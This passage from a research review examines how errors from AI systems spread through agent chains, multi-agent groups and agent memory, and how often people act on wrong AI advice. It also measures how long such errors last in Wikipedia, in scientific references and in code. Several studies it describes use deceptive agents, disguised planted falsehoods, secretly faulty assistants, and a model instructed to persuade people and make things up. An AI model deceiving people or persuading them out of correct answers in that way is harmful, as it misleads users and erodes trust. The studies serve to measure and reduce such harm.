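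Zhan and colleagues also drew dependency graphs for the three agents that show enough of their work: Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce. An arrow runs from one error to a later one if the later error is a claim that follows logically from the earlier claim or an action based on it. Tracing the arrows backwards leads to the source error. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 per cent of the source errors came in the first third of the run. Salesforce had fewer early source errors and made more than 40 per cent of its errors in the last third.

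An early error has more later steps to affect than a late one. If errors occurred evenly throughout a run, and each had the same small chance of affecting any given later step, about 56 per cent of the arrows would start in the first third. The 57 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that early errors are more likely than late ones to affect each later step. It is still a good reason to check early claims first, because more work comes after them.

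An arrow in these graphs also doesn't prove that one error caused the other. An agent may write two related false claims because it misread the same web page twice, and the second would have appeared even without the first. Zhan and colleagues call the arrows potential dependencies, which seems right.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the Salesforce agent for 20 of the questions, their measure of late propagation fell only slightly, from 43.4 to 42.7 per cent. This suggests that late propagation depends more on how the agent organizes its work than on the model it uses, although 20 questions is a small sample.

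### Finding the step that went wrong

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can identify which earlier step was responsible for a later error. They collected 693 runs by seven kinds of agent, with an average of 7.6 steps per run. Of these runs, 443 ended in a wrong answer.

Under their definition, a step is responsible if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the agent continue from there, would turn the wrong final answer into a right one. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. In practice, trained annotators identified the step by reading the run and tracing the error back, with suggestions from language models. The annotators agreed 98.9 per cent of the time on whether the run had gone wrong, but before discussing their differences they agreed on the responsible step only 77.9 per cent of the time.

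Language models did much worse. Given a whole run at once, the best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the step with the error in 41.1 per cent of failed runs, compared with 8.7 per cent for guessing. GPT-5 improved from 32.7 to 42.7 per cent when it read the run one step at a time, but it processed more than three times as much text. Errors in using tools, such as calling a program with the wrong settings, were the hardest to locate, and the five proprietary models averaged 11.6 per cent on them.

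Long runs were also harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3 per cent in runs of up to five steps to 23.9 per cent in runs of eleven or more. This is a problem for automatic dependency graphs, which would be most useful on long runs. The results probably understate what models can do on ordinary runs, because the researchers removed every run on which four model judges fully agreed, and all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

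The definition also has a gap when an agent makes two unrelated mistakes and either is enough to ruin the answer, because neither step then counts as responsible. The same problem arises in the case of the nurse who gets the same wrong dose from two chatbots.

### Agents that talk to each other and remember

In a group of agents, an error can come back to the agent that made it, now with apparent support from others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) presents a model of this process, fitted to several common systems of cooperating agents. A falsehood grows at first if:

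β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is how strongly agents pass the falsehood on, and δ is how strongly they correct it. A records which agents send messages to which, and ρ(A) summarizes how densely they are connected. If each of five agents sends messages to the other four, ρ(A) is 4. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.15, βρ(A) is 0.20, which is above δ, so the falsehood spreads. If each agent sends messages to only two others, βρ(A) is 0.10 and the falsehood dies out. βρ(A) and δ play the same roles as the growth rate g and the correction rate m, but they apply per step instead of per day.

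In a chain where messages travel only forwards, ρ(A) is zero, so the condition cannot hold. A falsehood can still pass down such a chain, and can reach many agents if one step supplies several others, but it can't return to an earlier step and reinforce itself.

Falsehoods that the researchers inserted without disguise had almost no effect in most settings. Those disguised to suit the agent's role did far more damage, as did those inserted at a well-connected point. Late corrections were also less likely to last, because the false claim had already spread through the record the agents worked from. Detecting a falsehood did not reliably contain it unless the system also undid or isolated the affected work.

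Several studies find that a false claim can outlast its source. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent holds part of the evidence, and the group has to combine the parts to work out what is true. Honest groups could do this, but one deceptive agent that held a key part made it much harder, and honest agents sometimes kept repeating the false evidence after the deceiver had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own reduced agreement on the false answer, but the group became uncertain instead of finding the right one. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a loop in which agents accept a false claim, remember it and publish it where other agents later find it by searching.

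These two experiments start with deliberate deception, so they don't show how often an ordinary mistake would spread, but they give some evidence about how long a falsehood can last.

Errors can also persist within a single agent, because many agents store notes from past conversations and consult them later. *HaluMem* (2025) tests such memory systems at three stages: extracting facts from a conversation, updating them, and answering questions from them. Existing systems tended to make and accumulate errors in the first two stages and then pass them on to the answers. Scoring only the answers would not show where those errors began.

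*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) gives a useful way to distinguish temporary influence from lasting influence. A group of agents agrees on something false in front of another agent. The researchers then question that agent either immediately, in the same conversation, or later, when it is alone and has only its memory of the event. An error that appears in the later test is much more likely to affect subsequent work.

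An agent may also follow a false memory even when it can work out the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent that had come to associate the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. Given a problem that mentioned Tuesday, it recognized that the correct answer was 61 but doubled it and answered 122. Teaching this agent more arithmetic wouldn't help. Someone would have to find the bad entry in its memory, and until then the entry could cause a wrong answer to every problem that mentions Tuesday.

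### Why errors grow in some experiments and shrink in others

The agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains could see the original question at every step and draw on their own knowledge of it. A model that reads a wrong statement about photosynthesis has probably seen the correct one thousands of times in training. Later translators could not correct the lorry driver's fine from their own knowledge. Once a translation had turned it into a fine for a bus, the correct version was only in a text that the next translator never saw.

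A hospital pharmacist can check the usual dose of a drug in a reference book, so a wrong dose has a fair chance of being corrected. But if a model's summary wrongly states that a patient has taken the drug before without trouble, the pharmacist can't check this unless someone asks the patient or opens the old notes.

Another difference is that the translation experiment measures how many new errors appear in a text that the researchers treat as true, while the revision experiment measures how many errors disappear from an answer that already contains them. A model that copies perfectly would do very well in the first experiment but remove no errors in the second. The strict instructions that protected the news items from changes would preserve a wrong dose just as well.

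The share of claims that are false can fall while the number of false claims rises. If a first answer has 10 claims and 4 are false, and a longer final answer has 40 claims and 8 are false, the share has halved but the number has doubled. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) reports a similar split in an experiment that fed generated text back to models. The number of complete false claims rose after recirculation, but the models explicitly endorsed fewer of them. Whether the problem appears to grow or shrink therefore depends on whether a study counts all appearances of false claims or only explicit endorsements. Counting appearances seems safer for measuring cumulative harm, because a person who copies a claim may leave out the cautious wording around it.

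The graphs in Zhan and colleagues' study contain only errors, so they can't show errors shrinking. A false claim that the agent later noticed and dropped has no arrows leading from it, and the corrected claim that replaced it doesn't appear.

The choice of tasks skews the results in both directions. Questions selected for producing errors will make agents look unreliable, and falsehoods spread more effectively through deceivers than through honest mistakes. Well-known encyclopedia topics favour correction, though even among those the average error score ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the pattern of connections between agents also influences whether a group amplifies or suppresses errors.

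Errors therefore do not generally tend to grow or to shrink. Ewing's claim that they multiply exponentially could be true of a densely connected group of agents that rarely check anything, but it is clearly false for the three-agent chains.

### Which results could become graph weights

The table of what happened to claims in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains is the best available source for the weights on the arrows of a dependency graph. About 30 per cent of the tracked claims, excluding true claims that went wrong, reached the next agent unchanged or worse. The share is about 52 per cent if weakened claims and claims with changed meanings also count as surviving errors. A weight between 0.3 and 0.5 would be a reasonable first guess for one model revising another's answer on a familiar topic.

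Multiplying the figures for the two handoffs gives an estimate that between 9 and 26 per cent of the false claims in the first answer would remain in the third. The real share may be higher, because a false claim that one agent misses may be harder than average for the next to catch.

The amplification factor of 0.644 compares the average scores of whole answers, including new claims, so it can't serve as a weight on the arrows between steps. The loss of 6 to 9 per cent per translation describes how often a step creates an error from correct material. A graph must also include that number, but as a property of each step rather than as a weight.

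To give the weight, the rates of 0.2 to 1.8 per cent from DeepHalluBench would need a different denominator, the number of actions for which the agent could have used a false claim. Suppose an agent plans 1,000 actions and 10 of them rest on false claims. If the agent could have used a false claim for only 50 of the actions, the weight is 10 / 50, or 0.20. If it could have done so for all 1,000, the weight is 0.01. Zhan and colleagues have the detailed runs from which the weight could be calculated.

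In Feng and colleagues' correction experiment, replacing false claims rescued 46 per cent of failed runs. This figure is the share of failures that would not occur without the false claims, so it can't serve as a weight, which is the share of false claims that lead to a failure. An agent might make ten harmless mistakes for every one that causes a failure, and correcting the harmful ones would still rescue many runs.

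The most direct method is to insert errors at random. Suppose 100 runs contain an inserted error and 40 of them end with a wrong answer, while only 15 of 100 otherwise identical runs do. If the inserted error and the ordinary causes of failure act independently, the weight w satisfies:

1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − w) = 0.40

This gives w = 0.29. A weight of 0.40 would include failures that would have happened without the inserted error. The inserted errors should also resemble real mistakes, because the weight depends on how the error is presented. The plain falsehoods in *From Spark to Fire* would give weights close to zero in most settings, and the disguised ones would give much larger weights.

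A graph like this is likely to have many arrows in the wrong place if it is built automatically. The best model in *AgentHallu* found the responsible step only 41 per cent of the time, and at that accuracy precise weights on the arrows would be of little use.

### Steps are not days

In Jamshidi and colleagues' experiment, a chain of three agents took about 33 seconds to run. In a hospital, the same number of handoffs, from a model's answer to a patient's record and from the record to a discharge letter, might take two weeks. If the answer contained a wrong dose, the patient could be exposed to it throughout that time. An amplification factor or a survival rate per step doesn't capture this difference because neither measures how long an error lasts.

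Converting steps into time requires knowing how often handoffs happen. Suppose a false claim has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each revision, so that removing it takes two revisions on average. The claim would last about two minutes in a shared document that agents revise every minute, and about two years in a manual that someone revises once a year. The correction rate m is about 0.5 per minute in the first case and 0.5 per year in the second, although experiments on both would report the same result per step.

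Harm can also build up between steps. Fifty people may read the manual and act on it during a year in which nobody revises it. These readers rely on the manual but don't add a step to the chain, so an experiment that counts only handoffs would miss them.

In an experimental chain, a later correction also completely replaces the earlier answer, because the researchers score the last answer and nobody has used the first. In practice, a nurse may already have copied the dose from the first answer when the third agent corrects it. Unless somebody tells the nurse, the patient could still receive the wrong dose, even if the amplification factor is below one.

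## Trials of whether people act on false outputs

A false output that nobody relies on does little harm beyond wasting the time it takes to reject it. Researchers can measure how often people rely on false outputs by giving them answers known to be wrong. Trials from 2025 and 2026 did this with students, paid volunteers and doctors. Depending on the trial, the wrong advice led between one in seven and more than half of participants to an answer they would otherwise have avoided.

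### Turning a trial into a reliance estimate

*From Text to Trust* (2025) uses a common definition of overreliance: of all the tasks where the AI was wrong, the share in which the person's decision matched the AI's. That share has no baseline. On a question with two options, people who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would match its wrong answer half the time. A reliance estimate has to subtract the mistakes people make on their own:

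reliance = share wrong after wrong advice − share wrong without advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report a trial with the groups needed to test whether people act on false outputs. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult ChatGPT, which had secret instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to the rest.

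People working alone got 54.2 per cent of the puzzles wrong. Those with access to the faulty assistant got 68.5 per cent wrong, so access raised the error rate by an estimated 14.3 percentage points. The published standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 19 points. The correct interval is probably wider, because the standard errors seem to have been calculated as if each person's seven answers came from seven different people.

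Participants opened the chat on only 52.8 per cent of the puzzles with faulty advice, so they never saw the false output on the rest. If an unopened chat has no effect, the estimated effect on people who read the wrong answer is 14.3 / 0.528, or 27 points. Shaw and Nave report that people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answer 79.8 per cent of the time, but many of them would presumably have given the same tempting answer without it.

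About 80 per cent of the people who read the false output gave an answer that matched it, but the model added only about 27 wrong answers per 100 readers. The cost c in the formula for cumulative harm already excludes losses that would have happened anyway, so anyone who uses the 27 and also deducts the baseline from c would be deducting it twice.

### People who would have said "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because the model they used nearly always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

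In the third experiment, participants without AI or any money at stake got 28 per cent right, declined 32 per cent and got 40 per cent wrong. Those who could consult the AI got 11 per cent right, declined only 2 per cent and got 87 per cent wrong. Of the 47-point reliance estimate, 17 points came from the fall in right answers and 30 (give or take about 5) from people who would otherwise have declined. A trial that measures only accuracy misses the fall in declined answers. That fall could matter a great deal in a hospital, where a nurse who knows that she doesn't know a dose will look it up.

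These participants asked the AI for advice on 88 per cent of the questions. Dividing by that share gives an estimate of about 54 points for people who saw the advice. The estimate was also 54 points in the fourth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, which suggests that this adjustment works reasonably well, at least for this task.

In the third experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. For each student, the researchers picked a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95 per cent on average). Each student then either talked for up to five minutes with a language model that argued for the wrong answer or saw a one-line hint with the wrong answer. The conversation changed the answers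 of 42 per cent of students, and the hint changed those of 17 per cent.

No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so the experiment didn't measure how often people switch by chance. For an earlier experiment, Jones and colleagues assumed that a person with confidence c would do so with probability (1 − c)/2. At 95 per cent confidence that is 2.5 per cent, which gives reliance estimates of about 40 points for the conversation and 15 for the hint. The estimate for the conversation probably overstates the effect of an ordinary mistake, because the model was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up.

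### Doctors who receive a wrong diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

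The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). For first-choice diagnoses, it was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These differences are averages over all six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, correct first-choice diagnoses fell by about 37 points on them.

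Every doctor had access to advice, so the 37 points are not a reliance estimate. They include both right answers lost to the errors and right answers that good advice would have added. In Shaw and Nave's trial, accuracy with wrong advice was 39.5 points lower than with right advice, but only 14.3 points lower than with no advice. The proportions may be quite different for doctors. At least some of the damage is probably real, since the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals to well below their unaided level.

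The Pakistani trial could still help a developer decide whether to fix such errors, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model at all would need results from a comparison group of doctors working without it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that a model made by itself. They had 46 doctors answer 16 skin-disease questions each, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources from CORA, a system that searches medical texts. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

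The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors had already chosen a wrong answer in 44 of these and the right one in 48. They abandoned the right answer in 17 of the 48 (35 per cent, with an interval of 22 to 49), and none of the 44 wrong answers became right. Wrong answers therefore rose from 44 to 61 out of 92, an increase of 18 percentage points. Doctors also abandoned a right answer in 6 decisions where CORA was right, so false outputs don't explain every such change. The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so it can't show how often doctors would have abandoned a right answer anyway.

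| Trial | Task | Wrong without advice | Wrong after wrong advice | Reliance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Puzzles, optional chat | 54.2% | 68.5% | 14 points (27 if they opened the chat) |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, third experiment | Film details, optional advice | 40% | 87% | 47 points (54 if they saw the advice) |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, fourth experiment | Film details, automatic advice | 38% | 92% | 54 points |
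| Jones and colleagues, conversation | Questions already answered correctly | 2.5% (assumed) | 42% | 40 points |
| Jones and colleagues, hint | Questions already answered correctly | 2.5% (assumed) | 17% | 15 points |
| Chanda and colleagues | Skin-disease questions | 48% | 66% | 18 points |

The estimates are highest for film details, which few people remember and nobody can work out. They are lower for the puzzles and the medical questions, partly because about half of the initial answers were already wrong, so wrong advice could not turn them from right to wrong.

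### What makes people more or less likely to follow wrong advice

A model's record affects how much people rely on it only if they can see that record. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some students first discussed four questions with an assistant that was always right, and others with one that was always wrong. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, the assistant that had been right later talked 67 per cent of students out of a right answer, compared with 21 per cent for the one that had been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

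This gives some experimental support to Weidinger and colleagues' argument that a more accurate model can be a greater hazard. At a reliance of 21 per cent, 100 false outputs mislead 21 people, but at 67 per cent it takes only 31 false outputs to mislead about as many. The two assistants were extreme cases, so differences between real models should be smaller. Where people rarely learn whether an answer was right, they may rely on good and bad models about equally. Halving the number of false outputs would then roughly halve the number of people misled.

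Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought at least one source supported CORA's answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for doctors who saw no support. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Doctors who already doubted their own answer might have been more inclined to see support in the sources. CORA's answer was wrong in all 48 cases, so any source that seemed to support it was misleading, perhaps because it covered the right disease without settling the question.

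More detailed explanations don't reliably stop people from acting on false outputs either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people shown the richest display of AI advice rejected 35.4 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 43.8 per cent for those shown the simplest. They also accepted more of the right advice (77.4 against 67.8 per cent). Because the advice was right three times out of four, their overall accuracy was still higher, at about 67 per cent against 62. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

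General warnings seem weak. Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but many still gave up right answers. A more specific warning worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors that used the same design of six cases with errors in three. One group saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. However, the traffic light is as much a second opinion as a warning, and it may work less well for natural errors than for planted ones because different models sometimes make the same mistake.

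Expertise reduces reliance on false outputs but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested decisions about tutoring, experienced tutors were wrong on 66.0 per cent of the questions where the AI was wrong, compared with 75.5 per cent for online volunteers. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors' advantage probably came from resisting bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that residents with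 more training were better protected.

Shaw and Nave's participants were more likely to follow wrong advice if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a reasoning test. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, participants consulted the AI less, but the estimate of their reliance on it fell only from 47 to 44 points in the third experiment and from 54 to 45 in the fourth.

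Wrong advice can also make people more confident. In Marcoccia and colleagues' second experiment, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. This could make an error last longer, since a person who feels sure has less reason to check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people with access to AI checked fewer facts when answering medical questions, and did worse.

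### Whether a correction undoes the belief

A falsehood can influence people's judgement even after they learn it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites a 2019 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Walter and Tukachinsky, which found that corrections reduce the effect of misinformation but don't fully erase it.

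Correcting a document may therefore not stop losses from accumulating. The shop's bookkeeper can correct all three price lists, but an employee who remembers the courier's charge as 4 dollars may still quote a customer too little the following month. Those losses would count as residual harm.

No study appears to have corrected people who had accepted a false output from a model and then given them a new decision that depends on the same fact. Jones and colleagues came close when they told students the correct answers, but they did not return to the same questions later. *When Generated Information Returns* separates a claim's official status from its continuing influence, but its subjects are models. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) used AI to correct false beliefs instead of causing them. The conversations reduced those beliefs but did not lastingly improve people's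 ability to recognize misinformation.

A suitable trial would need three groups. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose the wrong drug after seeing a false answer, 25 per cent after seeing a false answer and then a correction, and 15 per cent without ever seeing the false answer. The false answer then adds 45 percentage points, and the correction removes 35 of them. The remaining 10 points, or 22 per cent of the original effect, are the false answer's continued influence. Testing people again a month later would show whether that share grows as they forget the correction.

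### From planted errors to ordinary use

Most of these trials contained far more errors than people see in daily use. In a trial of an AI system for examining lung tissue, which is not a language model, the output was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, 2026). In 12 of those 120 (10 per cent), a pathologist adopted the wrong output and the diagnosis became less accurate. That rate is lower than any estimate in the table, but the pathologists could also examine the tissue themselves. Rare errors might also make people less watchful, and Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the effect they found would be as strong with advice that is usually right.

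The participants also knew they were in a study. Jones and colleagues' consent form mentioned deception, which may have made students more suspicious than they would be at home. But neither the students nor Chanda and colleagues' doctors could look anything up, so they had fewer ways than usual to catch an error. The tasks lasted minutes, and wrong answers harmed no patient or customer. A nurse on a busy ward has more reason to check a dose than a volunteer has to check the colour of a turtle, but may have less time.

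Every trial also gave its participants a question to resolve, but outside a trial, many people who ask a chatbot something never act on the reply. Suppose a service gives 500 false answers a day, 100 of them to people who have a decision to make. At a reliance of 27 per cent, the service causes 27 extra wrong decisions a day. Applying that rate to all 500 answers would give 135.

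## Records of how long false outputs last

Trials and experiments with agents usually end within minutes or hours, so they can't measure how long a false output lasts in ordinary use. Direct evidence comes from public records that keep their old versions, such as the edit history of an encyclopedia. Researchers can search these for when an error appeared and when, if ever, somebody removed it.

### Wikipedia hoaxes

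*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), written before chatbots were in common use, measures how long hoaxes survive on Wikipedia. It uses 21,218 hoax articles from the English edition, such as articles about people, places or events that didn't exist. Trusted editors check new articles in a process called patrol, and they reach 95 per cent of them within a day. An editor who suspects a hoax, during patrol or later, puts a warning on the article, and others discuss whether to delete it. The study counts survival time from patrol to the warning.

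Editors caught 90 per cent of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, 92 per cent within a day, 94 per cent within a week and 96 per cent within a month. About 1 per cent lasted more than a year. These few long-lived hoaxes account for most of the time that false articles were online. Out of 100 hoaxes, the 96 caught within a month lasted at most 80 days in total. The other four lasted at least 455 days in total, since three lasted a month or more and one lasted at least a year.

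The longer a hoax had survived, the less likely editors were to catch it soon. If a share s survives a period of t days, the average correction rate in that period is −log(s)/t, using natural logarithms. The published survival figures then give these rates:

| Period | Share surviving it | Correction rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| First day after patrol | 8% | 2.5 |
| Following day | 90% | 0.11 |
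| Month after the first day | 50% | 0.023 |
| Year after the first day | 18% | 0.005 |

The formulas for expected total harm assumed a constant correction rate, which would be badly wrong here. If the first day's rate had continued, no hoax would have lasted a month.

The decline has two likely causes. Editors check an article closely when it is new and seldom go back to it. They also catch the clumsy hoaxes first, which leaves the convincing ones. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax by reading alone. Participants were right only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, partly because they trusted well-formatted articles. A second patrol of the same kind might therefore miss most of what the first one missed. Software that also examined the author's history and mentions in other articles was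 right 86 per cent of the time.

Among the 1,175 hoaxes in the study that survived at least a week, the median had three views a day, and 1 per cent had 100 or more. Editors tended to catch popular hoaxes slightly sooner, but long-lived ones still collected more views in total, and 24 had more than 10,000.

Kumar and colleagues used five months of server logs to find out what linked to the hoaxes. Of the 213 hoaxes with usable traffic, 84 per cent had readers arriving from at most one source, and 7 per cent from five or more. These counts exclude works that relied on a hoax but didn't link to Wikipedia. For example, a nonfiction book listed Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god, as real before anyone exposed the Wikipedia article in 2015, and deleting the article didn't correct the book.

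All of these were invented articles, because Wikipedia has no way to mark one false sentence in an otherwise accurate article. Language models often produce single false sentences in otherwise accurate text, and such errors may well last longer, since patrollers check new articles.

### Estimating the correction rate

Editors had already removed every hoax in that sample. Records of recent errors usually include some that nobody has corrected yet, and leaving these out makes errors seem to last less time than they do.

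Suppose a researcher follows five errors for six months. Somebody corrects three of them, after 1, 2 and 4 months, and the other two are still uncorrected at the end. The corrected errors lasted 2.3 months on average, but that figure leaves out the two that lasted longest. Counting those two as six months each raises the average to 3.8 months, which is still too low because neither has been corrected yet.

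Statisticians call the two unfinished cases censored. They add up all the time during which somebody could have corrected an error, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 6 = 19 error-months. With three corrections in that time, the correction rate is:

m = 3 / 19 = 0.158 per month

If the rate is constant, the average error lasts 1/m, or 6.3 months.

This estimate is the rate that makes the observed data most probable. With a constant rate m, the probability density for a correction at time t is m × e^(−mt), and the probability that an error lasts beyond six months is e^(−6m). Multiplying these terms for all five errors gives m³ × e^(−19m), which is largest at m = 3/19. Three corrections are very little evidence, so a 95 per cent interval for the average duration is wide, from about 2 to 31 months.

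A Kaplan-Meier curve does not assume a constant rate. At each correction, it multiplies the surviving share by the fraction of errors under observation that were left uncorrected. In the example, the share falls to 4/5 after one month, to 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5 after two, and to 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5 after four. It then stays at 40 per cent until the observations end. The constant rate predicts 39 per cent at six months, so these five errors give no reason to reject it.

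Both calculations treat the errors as independent. If one editor corrected several of them in a single clean-up, the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent corrections would provide.

### Invented references in scientific papers

A chatbot asked for sources may list papers that don't exist. Lawyers have copied these made-up citations into court filings, and scientists have copied them into their own papers.

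Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers shared before peer review), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Software searched for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references also fail to match, for example because a journal is obscure, so the researchers subtracted the share that failed before language models were in wide use. They attribute the excess to invented references and estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 of them in 2025. The method can't identify with certainty which references are invented.

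Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions of the same papers. They estimate that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions, so authors, reviewers and editors had removed only about one in seven. The correction rate depends on the time between the two versions. If that averaged eight months, the rate would be −log(0.853)/8, or about 0.02 a month, and at that rate the average invented reference would last just over four years. The rate probably falls after publication, because an author can edit a preprint easily but has to ask a journal to correct an article.

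*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 published biomedical papers. Publishers had taken no action on over 98 per cent of these papers by February 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Many of the papers were recent, so we can't infer from the 98 per cent how long such references last. If the papers were nine months old on average, publishers acted at most 56 times in about 25,300 paper-months, a rate of 0.0022 a month. At that rate, an invented reference would last nearly 38 years on average. This isn't a forecast, because few people had looked for these references before the audit, and publishers can act faster once they have a list.

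How much harm the invented references do in that time depends on what relies on them. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two such references. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be invented. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, objected that the audit didn't separate references that matter to a paper's conclusions from incidental ones. His criticism is fair if the aim is to measure cumulative harm, because removing an incidental reference changes nothing else in the paper.

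### How often other papers repeat them

Papers cited nonexistent sources long before chatbots. The title of an 1887 Czech article on dysentery, "O úplavici", was mistaken for its author's name. *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* describes how later writers copied "O. Uplavici" from one another without reading the original, and how a major index catalogue then listed him with a doctorate.

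Recent evidence on repetition comes mostly from single cases. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, mentions a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) features an essay in which the researcher Williamson traces citations of an article he never wrote. He says the article has a "social half-life", which is a metaphor rather than a measured rate of decay.

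Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of references match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. Their main count probably misses some of the most repeated fabricated references, because it accepts a reference as real if Google Scholar has consistent evidence that several papers cite a work with the same title. A fabricated reference could meet that condition if enough authors copied it.

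Some of the 43 citations may also not have been copied from other papers, because a model with a persistent error could give the same invented title to many authors who never read one another's work. In a dependency graph, each of those papers would be linked to the model but not to the others, so correcting one paper would not correct the rest. Copied misprints or page numbers could help distinguish citations copied from other papers from those the model produced separately.

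### Faults in AI-written code

Programmers keep detailed histories of their code, so a fault in code is easier to date than a false sentence. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected 302,579 sets of changes by five AI coding tools in 6,299 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They ran checking software on the code before and after each set of changes. If a warning appeared only afterwards, on a line the tool had changed, they counted it as a new fault. They then searched the latest version of the project for the same warning with similar code around it.

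Of the 464,900 faults they could follow, 105,364 (22.7 per cent) were still there:

| Age of the fault | Faults followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If people removed faults at a constant rate high enough to clear nearly four-fifths of the newest group, practically none would be left after nine months, far fewer than actually remain. As with the hoaxes, people may remove the easy cases quickly and leave the rest. But the four groups contain different faults from different periods, so some of the pattern could come from changes in the tools or the projects.

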